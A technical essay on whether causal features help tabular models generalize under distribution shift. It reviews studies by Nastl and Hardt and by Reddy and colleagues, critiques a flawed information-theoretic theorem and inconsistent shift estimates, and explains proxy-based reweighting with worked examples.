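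State policy could itself change the rate of receipt, so the rival explanation does not rule out policy as a cause. Adding a column for each person's state would not settle the matter, because the four held-out states never appear in training. Researchers could instead add a numerical measure of each state's rules, such as the highest income at which a family of three qualifies. Many states in different regions probably have similar limits, so a model could learn the effect of a limit in one region and apply it in another. If the gap then narrowed, state policy would become a more credible cause, although the new column might also reflect other differences between states.

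A rule change within one state would give cleaner evidence. Suppose a state raised its income limit and its neighbours did not. If receipt then rose only in that state, among people with the same recorded features, the rules would be a cause of the outcome. If more people there also began to report incomes just below the new limit, the rules would influence a feature as well, and would therefore be a confounder.

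## Whether models limited to causal features transfer better

When the hidden variable that makes a correlation unstable is unknown, one possible remedy is to keep only the columns that affect the outcome. Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 tabular tasks in 2024. The causal columns did not predict better than the full table in held-out environments on any of the tasks. This is strong evidence against the remedy in these datasets, but it doesn't contradict the underlying theory, which assumes that the table records every direct cause of the outcome.

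### The argument for causal features

Write Z for all the direct causes of the outcome. If these causes produce the outcome in the same way everywhere, then

> P_e(Y | Z) = P(Y | Z) for every environment e

even if the causes themselves become more or less common. Other columns have no such protection, as the laptops showed.

The formal version of the claim covers every environment that could arise if someone set the features to arbitrary values without changing the process that produces the outcome. The model that follows this process has the smallest maximum error across these environments. Nastl and Hardt point out that this guarantee requires the features to include every direct cause of the outcome and the new environment to be one of those covered. Even then, another model may do much better when the features change only mildly.

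A hidden confounder breaks the first condition, even for a feature that really affects the outcome. Suppose laptops did help, so that owners pass 80% of the time and non-owners 70% in good schools, and 40% and 30% in weak ones. In the original region, 72.7% of owners and 34.4% of non-owners would pass, a 38-point advantage for owners. In the charity's region, the rates would be 47.3% and 65.6%, an 18-point advantage for non-owners. Yet in both regions, owning a laptop raises the pass rate by 10 points among students at the same kind of school. A model limited to causal features would keep the laptop column, so it would still fail to transfer.

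### How Nastl and Hardt sorted the columns

They classified each task's features by consulting published research and, for the intensive-care tasks, a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and there is little case for the reverse. The wider "arguably causal" set adds features that plausibly but not certainly affect the outcome, and features that affect the outcome but may also depend on it. A feature counted as anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and there is little case that it affects the outcome.

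In the TableShift version of the income task, models use 23 features, divided into four groups, to predict whether an employed adult earns more than $56,000. New England is the held-out region.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Causal (4) | Age, sex, race, place of birth |
| Added in the arguably causal set (11) | Education, occupation, type of employer, weekly hours, weeks worked, work last week, layoff, English ability, citizenship, state, recent childbirth |
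| Anti-causal (3) | Privately bought insurance, Medicaid, looking for work |
| Other (5) | Marital status, employer insurance, Medicare, relationship to the head of household, survey year |

The strict list omits education and occupation because income may also influence them, for instance by making college affordable. But both clearly affect income, and leaving a cause out of a model has the same effect as never recording it. Suppose that in every state, 60% of graduates and 20% of other people earn more than the threshold. If 40% of 40-year-olds are graduates in one state and 25% in another, then 36% of 40-year-olds pass the threshold in the first state and 30% in the second. The relation between age and income differs between the two states, although education has the same effect in both.

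The strict list therefore violates the theory's first condition by design. The arguably causal set is a fairer test, since Nastl and Hardt meant it to cover all the recorded direct causes.

### Accuracy with and without the other columns

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt ran 12 training methods, or 23 if the task had several usable training environments, with 50 configurations per method. They chose configurations by accuracy on validation rows from the training environments. The main results come from about 42,000 models.

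In all 16 tasks, the full table had the highest accuracy in both kinds of environment, up to the margin of error. The arguably causal set also did at least as well as the strict one in all 16, up to the same margin. Both counts include ties, so they show that the smaller sets never clearly won, but not that they lost every time. In the childhood lead task, for example, TableShift's models predicted "no" for every child even with all seven columns, so smaller sets could hardly do worse.

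The shift gap was significantly larger with the strict set than with the full table in seven tasks. The gap with the arguably causal set was indistinguishable from the gap with the full table in 15 tasks.

Hospital mortality was the only task in which the strict set had the smaller gap, and this was only because its models predicted survival for every patient. LightGBM trained on the full table had a larger gap but was still slightly more accurate on the held-out patients.

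In seven of the 16 tasks, models with the strict set did little more than predict the more common outcome. The original laptop example, in which laptops have no effect, shows how this can widen the gap. Without the laptop column, a model trained in the original region predicts that everyone passes. Its accuracy falls 18 points, from 60% to 42%, in the region with few good schools. With the column, accuracy falls only about 8 points, from 65% to 56.9%, because laptop ownership partly reflects the change in schools. In the charity's region the column does harm, so whether dropping a non-causal column helps depends on what has changed.

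The results for anti-causal features are consistent with this pattern. In the five tasks that had them, these features alone predicted no better than a constant in the training environments, and in two of those tasks they did extremely badly in the held-out environment. Yet adding them to the causal features improved held-out accuracy in all five.

As a possible explanation, Nastl and Hardt write that if environments are positive reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others. This holds when the weights depend only on the features (pure covariate shift), but it can fail when they also depend on the outcome. For example, the charity's region has the same four combinations of laptop ownership and exam result as the original region, but their proportions differ enough to reverse the best predictions.

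### Checks for wrong labels

Sorting features by judgment can produce mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt trained about 460,000 more models, mostly to test whether different choices would change the result. One at a time, they removed features from the strict set and added features to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random subsets of the columns in each of 14 tasks, leaving out the two intensive-care tasks because 500 subsets of 7,491 columns would be too few to learn much from. The tutoring task was the only one in which any reduced set beat the full table. The conclusions also held for balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight however rare one is.

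Nastl and Hardt also removed the anti-causal and other non-causal columns one at a time. Removing some of them, including marital status and employer insurance in the income task, significantly reduced held-out accuracy. They suggest that employer insurance reflects a person's economic and social surroundings, which would make it a proxy.

The tutoring exception is odd because every subset that beat the full table lacked the skill a problem tests, even though skill is clearly a cause of answering correctly. Nastl and Hardt found that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the held-out ones. A model may have learned skill-specific adjustments that work badly in the new schools.

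A larger problem with this task is that its "causal" set is partly anti-causal. Their list of 15 features includes first action, hint count, attempt count, the request for the last hint, and response time, so TableShift's models did have access to the columns that leak the outcome. Nastl and Hardt classify the first four as causal. But attempt count is an effect of the first answer, and they describe hint count as the number of hints on the problem, not the number a pupil requested. Moving one feature at a time cannot correct several wrong labels.

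Algorithms that infer causes from data helped little. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) finds sets of columns whose relation to the outcome is the same in every training environment, and keeps the columns that all these sets share. It identified causes in one of six tasks. Of two older algorithms that use conditional independence, PC identified causes in four of 14 tasks and FCI in one. FCI allows for hidden variables, but it found that high blood pressure causes diabetes, which Nastl and Hardt regard as the wrong way round. None of the sets of columns these algorithms selected beat the arguably causal features.

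*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) explains that ICP often returns nothing when the training environments are too alike or when a hidden confounder affects the outcome. ICP's failures here are therefore consistent with hidden confounding but do not establish it. In *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023), a newer method recovered more of Nastl and Hardt's causal features than its ordinary counterpart in four of six tasks. This comparison measures how well the methods find causal features, not how well they predict in new places.

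Nastl and Hardt also ran five causally motivated training methods, including IRM and V-REx, on the eight tasks with enough training environments. None did better than ordinary training with the arguably causal features. The methods may have recovered something like the causal features, or they may predict weakly. Reddy and colleagues later re-ran eight of the tasks. They also varied the mix of causes and effects among 50 simulated features, and ordinary training stayed competitive even when effects were present. This suggests that ordinary training doesn't do well only because most columns in such tables are causes of the outcome.

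### Objections to the study

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the selected features do not meet the theory's conditions. They used Nastl and Hardt's plots of concept shift for each feature to examine three tasks in which models using all features had the largest advantage. Birthplace and race in the income task, and age, vision difficulty and cognitive difficulty in the public-insurance task, are all labelled causal but show large shifts, while many features without that label show almost none. They conclude that either the labels are wrong or unmeasured confounders are present.

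Both explanations are plausible, but the plots are weak evidence for them. The plots use TableShift's measure of concept shift, which does not use outcomes from the new environment, so a feature may score highly just because its own distribution differs. For example, the insurance task splits people by disability, so rates of vision and cognitive difficulty are bound to differ between the two groups.

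Machlanski and colleagues also criticize Nastl and Hardt for not checking whether features were stable before including them. But a feature set chosen for stability would no longer test whether causal features transfer better. And as Kostin and colleagues note, no amount of training data can show that a relation will remain stable in a new environment.

The more basic objection, that the recorded causes are not necessarily all the causes, is valid, and Nastl and Hardt largely agree. They write that relationships between their causal features and the outcome may be confounded, and that their findings challenge how realistic the theory's assumptions are, not the theory itself. (The first version, from February 2024, had the blunter title *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains*.) The second condition can fail too, because the effect of a cause may depend on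 the place. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California.

### How strong the shift must be

The held-out environments may also have been too similar to the training ones for causal features to win. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in which

> y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a group of features labelled non-causal, s scales the influence of r, and the noise has variance 1. The models are trained at s = 1. Suppose x and r are independent and have mean zero, and let V be the variance of b·r. In a new environment, the expected squared error is 1 + (1 − s)²V for a model with all features and 1 + s²V for a model with x alone. The full model is better at s = 1, but at s = −1 its error is 1 + 4V, compared with 1 + V for the causal model. The errors are equal at s = ½, so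 the causal model is better once the other features lose more than half their original influence.

The simulation favours stable features more than causal ones. In its equation, r helps produce y, so one could equally call r a cause whose effect changes sign. Nastl and Hardt's own simulations shift the outcome, the features or the confounders separately, by increasing amounts. The full set of features predicted best unless only the anti-causal features shifted and the shift was strong, in which case causal features predicted better.

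Training methods tested on medical data show a similar pattern. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), methods designed to work in new environments clearly beat empirical risk minimization (ERM) only when the researchers added an extreme spurious correlation and reversed it in the test data. Even then, these methods did much worse than ERM did without the added correlation.

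Keeping only causes is also stricter than the theory requires. According to Kostin and colleagues, if there are no hidden confounders, the best stable set leaves out only those effects of the outcome whose mechanisms have changed, and anything downstream of them. For example, a symptom that relates to a disease in the same way everywhere can stay. With hidden confounders, there may be as many as 2^(d/4) candidate sets for d features, or 128 for the 28 columns of the food-stamps task.

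Labelled rows from the new environment can help choose among the candidates. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of rows needed is inversely proportional to the difference in error between candidates. With too few rows, no algorithm can reliably pick the better set. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, and causal knowledge is most useful in those cases.

*CAFE* (2026) reports a more favourable result for causal information on census data. Its system builds new columns from existing ones, guided by an approximate causal structure. It kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a rival that built columns from correlations did worse than the raw table. But CAFE does not restrict the model to causal features, so its results do not contradict Nastl and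 Hardt's finding.

Nastl and Hardt suggest pneumonia as a case where causal modelling could be useful. Researchers had used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. Patients with asthma died less often than others, but only because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. A model trained on these records would rate asthmatic patients as low-risk and might recommend treatment at home. Dropping non-causal columns would not prevent this mistake, because asthma plausibly affects a patient's risk and would stay in the model. The model would also need to account for their hospital treatment to estimate the danger at home.

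## The claim that shifting confounders explain why ordinary training does well

On most tabular benchmarks, ordinary training (ERM) has roughly matched or beaten the methods designed for new environments. Nastl and Hardt also found that models trained on every column predict at least as well as models limited to causes of the outcome. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden confounders explain both results. They claim that if a confounder's distribution changes between environments, a model has to learn relations specific to each environment, and that columns that don't affect the outcome can help with this. A small example shows that this can happen, but the general theorem behind the claim is wrong, and some of the measurements meant to support it have impossible values.

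### A positive effect with a negative slope

The simulations in the paper use data of roughly this form, where U is a hidden confounder and the noise has variance 1:

> X = U + noise
> Y = X − 2U

Wherever U is fixed, Y rises by 1 when X rises by 1, so the slope is 1. Now suppose that U is constant within each environment but differs between environments, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 9. A regression on the pooled data estimates the slope as the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The variance of X is 9 + 1 = 10, and the covariance is 10 − 2 × 9 = −8, so

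> pooled slope = 1 − 2 × (9/10) = −0.8

The pooled line slopes downwards, although the line within every environment slopes upwards. The pooled slope is wrong, but it still predicts Y much better than the within-environment slope, because it accounts for U. A high X usually comes with a high U, which lowers Y by twice as much as X raises it. The table gives the mean squared error of three ways to predict Y.

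| Prediction | Training environments | New environment with U = 10 | U = 10, and X = −U + noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (the causal slope) | 36 | 400 | 400 |
| −0.8 × X (the pooled slope) | 3.6 | 7.2 | 1,447 |
| X − 2 × the environment's mean of X | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |

The third prediction adds one column, the mean of X in each environment. Because the noise averages out, this mean equals U, and a regression with both columns recovers the slope of 1. Using this regression in a new environment requires enough rows of features to calculate the mean, but no outcomes.

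In the last column of the table, the confounder's effect on the feature is reversed, much as the charity reversed the link between school quality and laptops. The causal slope has the smallest error in this column. The example therefore explains the success of ordinary training only when the confounder's distribution changes and its effect on the features stays the same.

The environment means work perfectly here because U doesn't vary within an environment. If 8 units of U's variance lay between environments and 1 within them, the regression with environment means would give X a slope of 0 instead of 1. U does vary within environments in Reddy and colleagues' simulations. In their non-linear simulations, when U's values in the test environments overlapped little with those in training, environment statistics improved both XGBoost and a neural network. Adding other columns that depend on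 U improved them more.

### Measuring predictions in bits

The general argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For variables A and B, it is a sum over all pairs of values:

> I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) · log₂ [ p(a,b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Mutual information is zero if the variables are independent, and it never exceeds the uncertainty in either one. A variable with two values has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, as much as a fair coin toss. In the original laptop region, where 60% of pupils pass, the uncertainty about a pupil's result is 0.971 bits. Once we know whether the pupil owns a laptop, the uncertainty falls to an average of 0.911 bits, so the mutual information between laptops and results is 0.060 bits. Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C), is the mutual information between A and B calculated separately for each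 value of C and then averaged.

High mutual information does not guarantee accurate predictions. In the charity's region, laptop ownership carries 0.061 bits about the result, slightly more than in the original region, but the rule "owners pass, the others fail" is right for only 37% of pupils. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give a more extreme example, in which a classifier's predictions carry a full bit of information although it always predicts the wrong one of two equally common outcomes.

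### A decomposition with six terms

Let E be the environment, Ŷ the model's prediction, and φ the model's representation of the features, meaning the internal values from which it calculates Ŷ. In a neural network, φ is usually the last layer before the output. The decomposition is

> I(Y;Ŷ) = I(φ;Y|E) − ½ I(φ;E|Y) + ½ I(Y;E) + ½ I(φ;E) − ½ I(Y;E|φ) − I(φ;Y|Ŷ)

| Term | Name in the paper | What it measures |
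|---|---|---|
| I(φ;Y\|E) | Conditional informativeness | Information about the outcome within each environment |
| I(φ;E\|Y) | Variation | Information about the environment among rows with the same outcome |
| I(Y;E) | Label shift | How much the outcome rates differ between environments |
| I(φ;E) | Feature shift | How much the representation differs between environments |
| I(Y;E\|φ) | Concept shift | What the environment adds about the outcome once φ is known |
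| I(φ;Y\|Ŷ) | Residual | Information about the outcome that φ contains but the prediction loses |

This equation holds whether or not there is a confounder. The chain rule for mutual information gives two expressions for I(φ;Y), one with label shift and concept shift, the other with feature shift and variation. The decomposition averages them, which produces the halves, and subtracts the residual.

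Reddy and colleagues then claim that the four middle terms cancel if a hidden confounder influences both features and outcome, and if the features either all cause the outcome or all result from it. That would leave

> I(Y;Ŷ) = I(φ;Y|E) − I(φ;Y|Ŷ)

A good model would then maximize conditional informativeness and keep the residual small. This would support methods that learn a separate relation for each value of the confounder, such as the mixture-of-experts model of Prashant and colleagues. It would also explain why invariance methods do badly, since they are designed to reduce terms that cancel anyway. By the paper's count, the features cause the outcome in 11 of the 16 benchmark tasks. The other five mix causes and effects, so the theorem does not cover them.

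### Why the middle terms need not cancel

The proof for features that cause the outcome relies on two inequalities:

> I(φ;E|Y) ≥ I(φ;E)
> I(Y;E) ≥ I(Y;E|φ)

But the chain rule also implies an identity that holds for any three variables:

> I(φ;E) − I(φ;E|Y) = I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|φ)

The first inequality requires the left side to be zero or negative, and the second requires the right side to be zero or positive. Since the two sides are equal, both inequalities can hold only if both sides are zero. The proof therefore assumes the cancellation it is supposed to establish. The same problem arises for features that result from the outcome, where both inequalities are reversed.

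Reddy and colleagues derived the inequalities from a causal diagram. They argue that conditioning on the outcome opens a new path between features and environment, which should increase the information one carries about the other. A diagram can show that two variables are independent, but generally not whether conditioning strengthens or weakens a dependence. Conditioning on the outcome may open a new path but also remove most of the dependence that was already there.

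This happens whenever the outcome is nearly a copy of the feature. Suppose that pupils pass a course mainly by handing in a project. In one region, all the schools are good and 80% of pupils hand in the project. All of those pupils pass, as do 2% of the rest. In another region of equal size, all the schools are weak and 20% of pupils hand it in. Of those pupils, 98% pass, and none of the rest do. School quality influences both whether pupils hand in the project (the feature) and whether they pass (the outcome), but the table has no column for it.

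Knowing whether a pupil handed in the project gives 0.278 bits of information about the region. Among pupils with the same result, it gives only 0.001 bits, because the result almost completely determines whether they handed in the project. The first inequality fails here because it requires the second number to be at least as large as the first.

A model that predicts a pass for everyone who hands in the project has 0.962 bits of mutual information with the outcome. The shortened formula gives 0.686 bits. The missing 0.28 bits come from differences between the regions. Pupils in the first region pass far more often and also hand in more projects, so handing in the project predicts this difference too.

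The correct version keeps that part:

> I(Y;Ŷ) = I(φ;Y|E) + [ I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|φ) ] − I(φ;Y|Ŷ)

The expression in square brackets depends on the model's representation, so a model can become more informative by better predicting differences between environments, as well as by learning the relations within them. If the bracket is negative, relations that are informative within each environment can be useless in the pooled data. This happens when the original region is pooled with the charity's region, although the theorem does not cover that case because more than the confounder's distribution changes. Laptops carry about 0.06 bits of information within each region and none in the pooled data.

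Even without the theorem, the linear example shows that information about the environment can improve predictions when the mix of hidden groups changes. This weaker claim does not imply that every successful model has to learn environment-specific relations.

### Estimates that contradict each other

Reddy and colleagues estimated the shifts in eight TableShift tasks to show that hidden confounding affects real data. In the first version of their paper, from 2025, they report four quantities for each task, which they calculated from the features rather than from a model's representation. Readers can check these against the identity, because any three of the quantities determine the fourth.

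| Task | Label shift I(Y;E) | Covariate shift I(X;E) | Covariate shift given the outcome I(X;E\|Y) | Reported concept shift I(Y;E\|X) | Concept shift implied by the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.068 | 0.097 | 0.107 | 2.032 | 0.078 |
| Food stamps | 0.030 | 0.108 | 0.126 | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Income | 0.075 | 0.147 | 0.168 | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Public insurance | 0.412 | 0.222 | 0.231 | 1.945 | 0.421 |
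| Unemployment | 0.019 | 0.114 | 0.117 | 2.010 | 0.022 |
| Diabetes | 0.048 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Hypertension | 0.183 | 0.037 | 0.090 | 1.883 | 0.236 |
| Tutoring | 0.260 | 0.306 | 0.293 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Seven of the eight reported values for concept shift exceed the maximum of 1 bit. For food stamps, the maximum is only about 0.73 bits, because about a fifth of households receive them. The eighth value, for tutoring, is possible by itself but inconsistent with the other three columns.

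The implied values in the last column aren't reliable either, because the label-shift estimates also look too high. With equal numbers of rows from the two groups, the hypertension rates of 40.2% and 58.4% give a label shift of 0.024 bits, compared with a reported 0.183. For public insurance, the rates of 22.4% and 63.6% give 0.129 bits, compared with 0.412.

The most likely cause is the estimation method. The code published by Reddy and colleagues uses the NPEET library, whose nearest-neighbour methods estimate mutual information from the distances between rows. These methods are designed for continuous measurements, but most survey tables contain columns with only a few possible values. Many rows therefore coincide exactly, and the distances between neighbours provide little information about how the data are distributed.

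The paper also reports that every estimate differs significantly from zero, based on ten random subsets of up to 40,000 rows. That test measures how much the estimates vary between subsets, so it cannot detect a bias shared by all ten. The small standard deviations (at most 0.004 for concept shift) are what one would expect from such a bias. Shuffling the environment labels among the rows would be a better check, because the true shifts would then be zero and any shift still estimated would be bias.

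### Every kind of shift without a confounder

Even correct estimates would not have shown that a hidden confounder shifted, because other combinations of causes also change P(X), P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X | Y). Reddy and colleagues reason that a shift in a hidden confounder changes all four, and that finding all four changes in a dataset therefore indicates such a shift.

Suppose laptops help pupils, and nothing else influences both ownership and results within a region. In one region, 60% of pupils own a laptop, and 70% of owners pass, compared with 50% of non-owners. In a second region, 20% of pupils own a laptop, and a strict marking board lowers both pass rates by 20 points.

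| | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who own a laptop | 60% | 20% |
| Pupils who pass | 62% | 34% |
| Owners who pass | 70% | 50% |
| Passing pupils who own a laptop | 67.7% | 29.4% |

All four distributions change, but comparing owners with non-owners within either region still gives the true effect of a laptop, 20 points. If there were a confounder, this comparison would give the wrong effect.

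In the pooled data, the region itself is a confounder because it affects both the number of laptops and the marking, and a pooled regression would overestimate the benefit of a laptop. But by that definition, every dataset in which environments affect both features and outcomes has a hidden confounder whenever the model omits the environment. The explanation would then mean only that the environments differ, and a researcher could not tell from it whether to look for a variable such as school quality or for two unrelated changes.

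Hiding income in the hypertension data would allow a more demanding test of this explanation too. If the explanation is right, the advantage of ordinary training over invariance methods should grow as the incomes in held-out groups differ more from those in training.

### How the methods compared

Many of the experimental results would look the same without a confounder, which is also the weakness of the shift estimates. The first version compares XGBoost and an ordinary neural network with group DRO, IRM and V-REx. These are average accuracies in per cent, with the features divided as in Nastl and Hardt's study.

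| Method | In distribution, all features | Out of distribution, causal only | Out of distribution, arguably causal | Out of distribution, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.22 | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Neural network | 83.64 | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO | 78.40 | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| IRM | 71.17 | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| V-REx | 59.74 | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

With all features, XGBoost beats IRM by 12 points out of distribution. However, Reddy and colleagues did not tune the models in this table. For each method and task, they averaged the results of five randomly chosen configurations. The number of tasks behind the averages is also unclear. The caption of their chart gives eight, but the text describes the six tasks that have more than one training environment, a requirement of IRM and V-REx.

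The low scores of IRM and V-REx probably result from failed training. Always predicting the more common training outcome would be right about 75% of the time in distribution across the eight tasks, and about 78% across the six. IRM and V-REx both score below that. An invariance method that discards unstable information should do at least as well as this constant prediction, which needs no features.

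Group DRO and IRM still did worse on average than the neural network after tuning. In a second comparison on five tasks, Reddy and colleagues tried 100 configurations of each method, chose the best by validation accuracy in the training environments, and ran it with five random seeds. The network averaged 83.67% in distribution and 80.89% out of distribution, group DRO averaged 82.48% and 79.64%, and IRM averaged 67.65% and 65.48%.

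On food stamps, IRM scored 80.91% and 78.01%, with no variation between seeds. Those are the shares of households without food stamps in the two groups, so IRM evidently predicted "no" for everyone. On diabetes, it averaged 42.54%, with a standard deviation of 36.5 points. About one person in eight in the data has diabetes, so this is roughly what would happen if two of the five runs predicted "no diabetes" for everyone and the other three predicted "diabetes" for everyone. The out-of-distribution figures fit the same pattern.

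These runs are very weak evidence on whether invariance is the wrong goal when there is a hidden confounder. In TableShift's own comparison, which used more careful tuning, IRM was also less accurate than an ordinary network, so the ranking may be right. But IRM's optimization often fails, and that can explain such a ranking without confounding.

Reddy and colleagues also found that methods with a larger difference between conditional informativeness and residual were more accurate. Some such relation is almost inevitable, because that difference equals I(Y;Ŷ) minus the bracketed term in the corrected formula, and a model whose predictions carry more information about the outcome is usually more accurate, with or without a confounder.

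The bracketed term was close to zero in most of their measurements on trained models, which they attribute to hidden confounding. It would also be close to zero if knowing the environment did little to help predict the outcome, both before and after the model was given the features. Comparing the methods is also difficult because XGBoost has no last layer, so its representation consisted of its raw output scores and SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. This difference in representation may partly explain XGBoost's lead in conditional informativeness.

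### Where the benefit of extra columns comes from

XGBoost's out-of-distribution accuracy rises from 69.92% with causal features to 77.00% with all features. Reddy and colleagues attribute such gains to "informative covariates", columns that, like the laptops in the original example, neither affect the outcome nor result from it but still carry information about it once the other features are known.

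Almost all of the gain, 6.80 of the 7.08 points, comes from moving from the strict causal set to the arguably causal one, which adds likely causes such as education in the income task. Adding the non-causal columns to complete the table contributes the other 0.28 points. The same step lowers accuracy for the neural network, group DRO and V-REx by between 0.5 and 1.2 points. IRM gains 1.9 points, but its accuracy is so low that the gain means little. On these averages, the main lesson is that leaving out likely causes lowers accuracy substantially.

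The accompanying theory is partly right. A column that carries new information about the outcome within environments always increases the total information available there. Reddy and colleagues also claim that such a column always reduces concept shift, but in the proof they write that conditioning "usually" reduces mutual information, so the claim can fail when it does not.

In a hypothetical example, two regions differ only in the frequencies of four kinds of school. In the first region, half the pupils attend schools where everyone owns a laptop and passes, and the other half attend schools where nobody owns one and everyone fails. In the second, half attend schools where everyone owns a laptop and fails, and the other half attend schools where nobody owns one and everyone passes. Half the pupils pass in each region, so a table without a laptop column shows no concept shift. Adding that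 column makes concept shift nearly as large as it can be, because laptop owners always pass in the first region and always fail in the second.

Real proxies are rarely so misleading, and they work well in the paper's simulations. In one, the confounder had means of −2 and 2 in the training environments and 0 and 4 in the test environments, and the squared error fell as the number of proxies rose from 0 to 20. The error also fell in a simulation with a single proxy as that proxy became less noisy. But every proxy in these simulations depends on the confounder in the same way in every environment, which isn't true in the example of the charity's laptops.

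### The published version and the follow-up

The paper appeared at ICLR in 2026. In the published abstract, Reddy and colleagues still write that they "prove that generalization requires learning environment-specific relationships". Their conference slides include both inequalities and the shortened formula unchanged, and the code page lists no correction.

The accuracies may have changed since the first version. The slides repeat that version's figures for the three feature sets, but a summary on the website Paper Notes gives different ones. It lists XGBoost's out-of-distribution accuracy as 64.35% with causal features, 72.80% with arguably causal features and 72.90% with all features, and IRM's as 62.75% with all features. If these are the final numbers, the non-causal columns add only 0.1 points to XGBoost's accuracy, and its lead over IRM shrinks from 12 points to 10.

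Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) build on the same group's earlier argument in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*. They propose that boosted trees do well on tables because they implicitly find groups of rows that act as stable environments, then predict well within each group. (Abbavaram is the earlier paper's first author, listed there as Reddy.) Their proposal would fill a gap in the original explanation, since XGBoost does not receive the environment labels and would have to infer the differences from the features. The slides for the new paper reuse the shortened formula, so any result that depends on it needs a new proof. The idea about boosting could still be tested separately, for example by hiding a known confounder and checking whether the trees' groups match its values.

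Other researchers are less confident that flexible models cope with hidden confounders. *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (Nava, Bühlmann and Sigrist, 2026) warns that such models may learn associations created by a confounder instead of stable signals. Its remedy is meant for confounders that affect many columns at once and so make them vary together. Before fitting the trees, the method shrinks the directions in which the features vary most. *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) also treats hidden confounding as a particular difficulty for prediction under distribution shift, and still looks for invariance in confounded data. The linear example is compatible with both positions. The pooled slope predicts well in a new environment where U is 10, but its error becomes about 200 times larger if the confounder's effect on X also changes sign.

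## Using proxies for the unmeasured variable

Liu and colleagues could add English ability to the income task because the census survey had recorded it. No register records school quality, so a researcher has to use a proxy, such as whether the school has a science laboratory. In simulations by Reddy and colleagues, models trained in the ordinary way could benefit from proxy columns. Several other methods are designed to use a proxy to correct a model's predictions when the mix of hidden categories changes.

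Adding the proxy as one more feature solves only part of the problem. Suppose 70% of good schools and 10% of weak ones have a laboratory, and that laboratories affect neither laptop ownership nor exam results. In the original region, 78.8% of laptop owners at schools with a laboratory pass, compared with 65.0% in the region where good schools are rare. This drop is smaller than the one for all laptop owners, from 72.7% to 47.7%. But the relation between features and outcome still changes, because a larger share of the schools with a laboratory are weak in the second region.

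### From proxy to prediction in three steps

Prashant and colleagues assume a causal graph in which the hidden confounder affects the features, the outcome and the proxy. The features may also affect the outcome, or the reverse. The proxy is connected to the features and outcome only through the confounder, so among pupils at the same kind of school, knowing whether the school has a laboratory doesn't help predict laptops or results. Training rows contain the features, outcome and proxy, but test rows contain only the features.

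The first step infers the hidden category. A neural network, the encoder, reads the features x and gives each hidden category u a probability. A table of probabilities, the decoder, turns these into a prediction of the proxy S:

> P(S | x) = Σ_u P(S | u) · P(u | x)

Training adjusts both parts until the predictions fit the recorded proxies. Under the assumed graph, features can help predict the laboratory only through the information they carry about the school. Since the number of categories is unknown, the method starts with one and adds more until the error on validation rows stops falling.

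The second step trains a mixture of experts, with a separate predictor for each category. The model's prediction is the average of the experts' predictions, weighted by the category probabilities from the first step. The experts share every layer except the last, which reduces overfitting when a category has few rows.

The third step corrects the weights for the new environment:

> P_new(u | x) = P_train(u | x) · w(u) / Σ_v P_train(v | x) · w(v), with w(u) = P_new(u) / P_train(u)

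The method estimates w by comparing the features of the test rows with those of the training rows. This requires a batch of test rows, but no outcomes or retraining.

### Reweighting two kinds of school

Assume that the first two steps have found the correct quantities for the original laptop region, and that the model now moves to the region with few good schools. There, 23.5% of pupils own a laptop. Ownership is 90% in good schools and 20% in weak ones, so the share g of pupils in good schools must satisfy 0.9g + 0.2(1 − g) = 0.235, which gives g = 5%. The ratio w is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for good schools and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for weak ones. For a laptop owner, the corrected weight of good schools is

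> 0.818 × 0.1 / (0.818 × 0.1 + 0.182 × 1.9) = 0.191

The experts predict pass rates of 80% and 40%, so the new prediction is 0.8 × 0.191 + 0.4 × 0.809 = 47.7%, which is the true rate. The same calculation gives 40.3% for pupils without a laptop, which is also the true rate. Without the correction, the model would predict that 51% of the region's pupils pass, when only 42% do.

Now suppose the training region had only good schools. The model learns that 80% of pupils pass, with or without a laptop, and has no expert for weak schools. The ratio for weak schools would be 0.95/0, which is undefined. The model therefore predicts 80% for everyone in a region where 42% pass. The researcher could tell that something had changed because laptop ownership fell from 90% to 23.5%. But the training data contain no information about the pass rate in weak schools, which could be 10% or 70%, so no reweighting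 can recover it.

A category that is merely rare in training causes a milder version of the problem. If 10 of 1,000 training pupils attended weak schools, those ten would almost entirely determine the prediction for the new region. Even if the model correctly identified all ten as weak-school pupils, its estimate of their pass rate would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

### Conditions for recovering the hidden category

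A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it fits the distribution of the observed data. Prashant and colleagues need several conditions for identifiability. The most important is that every hidden category in the test data also occurred in training, which is called the support condition. Both the confounder and the proxy must also be discrete, though a researcher can divide a continuous proxy into ranges.

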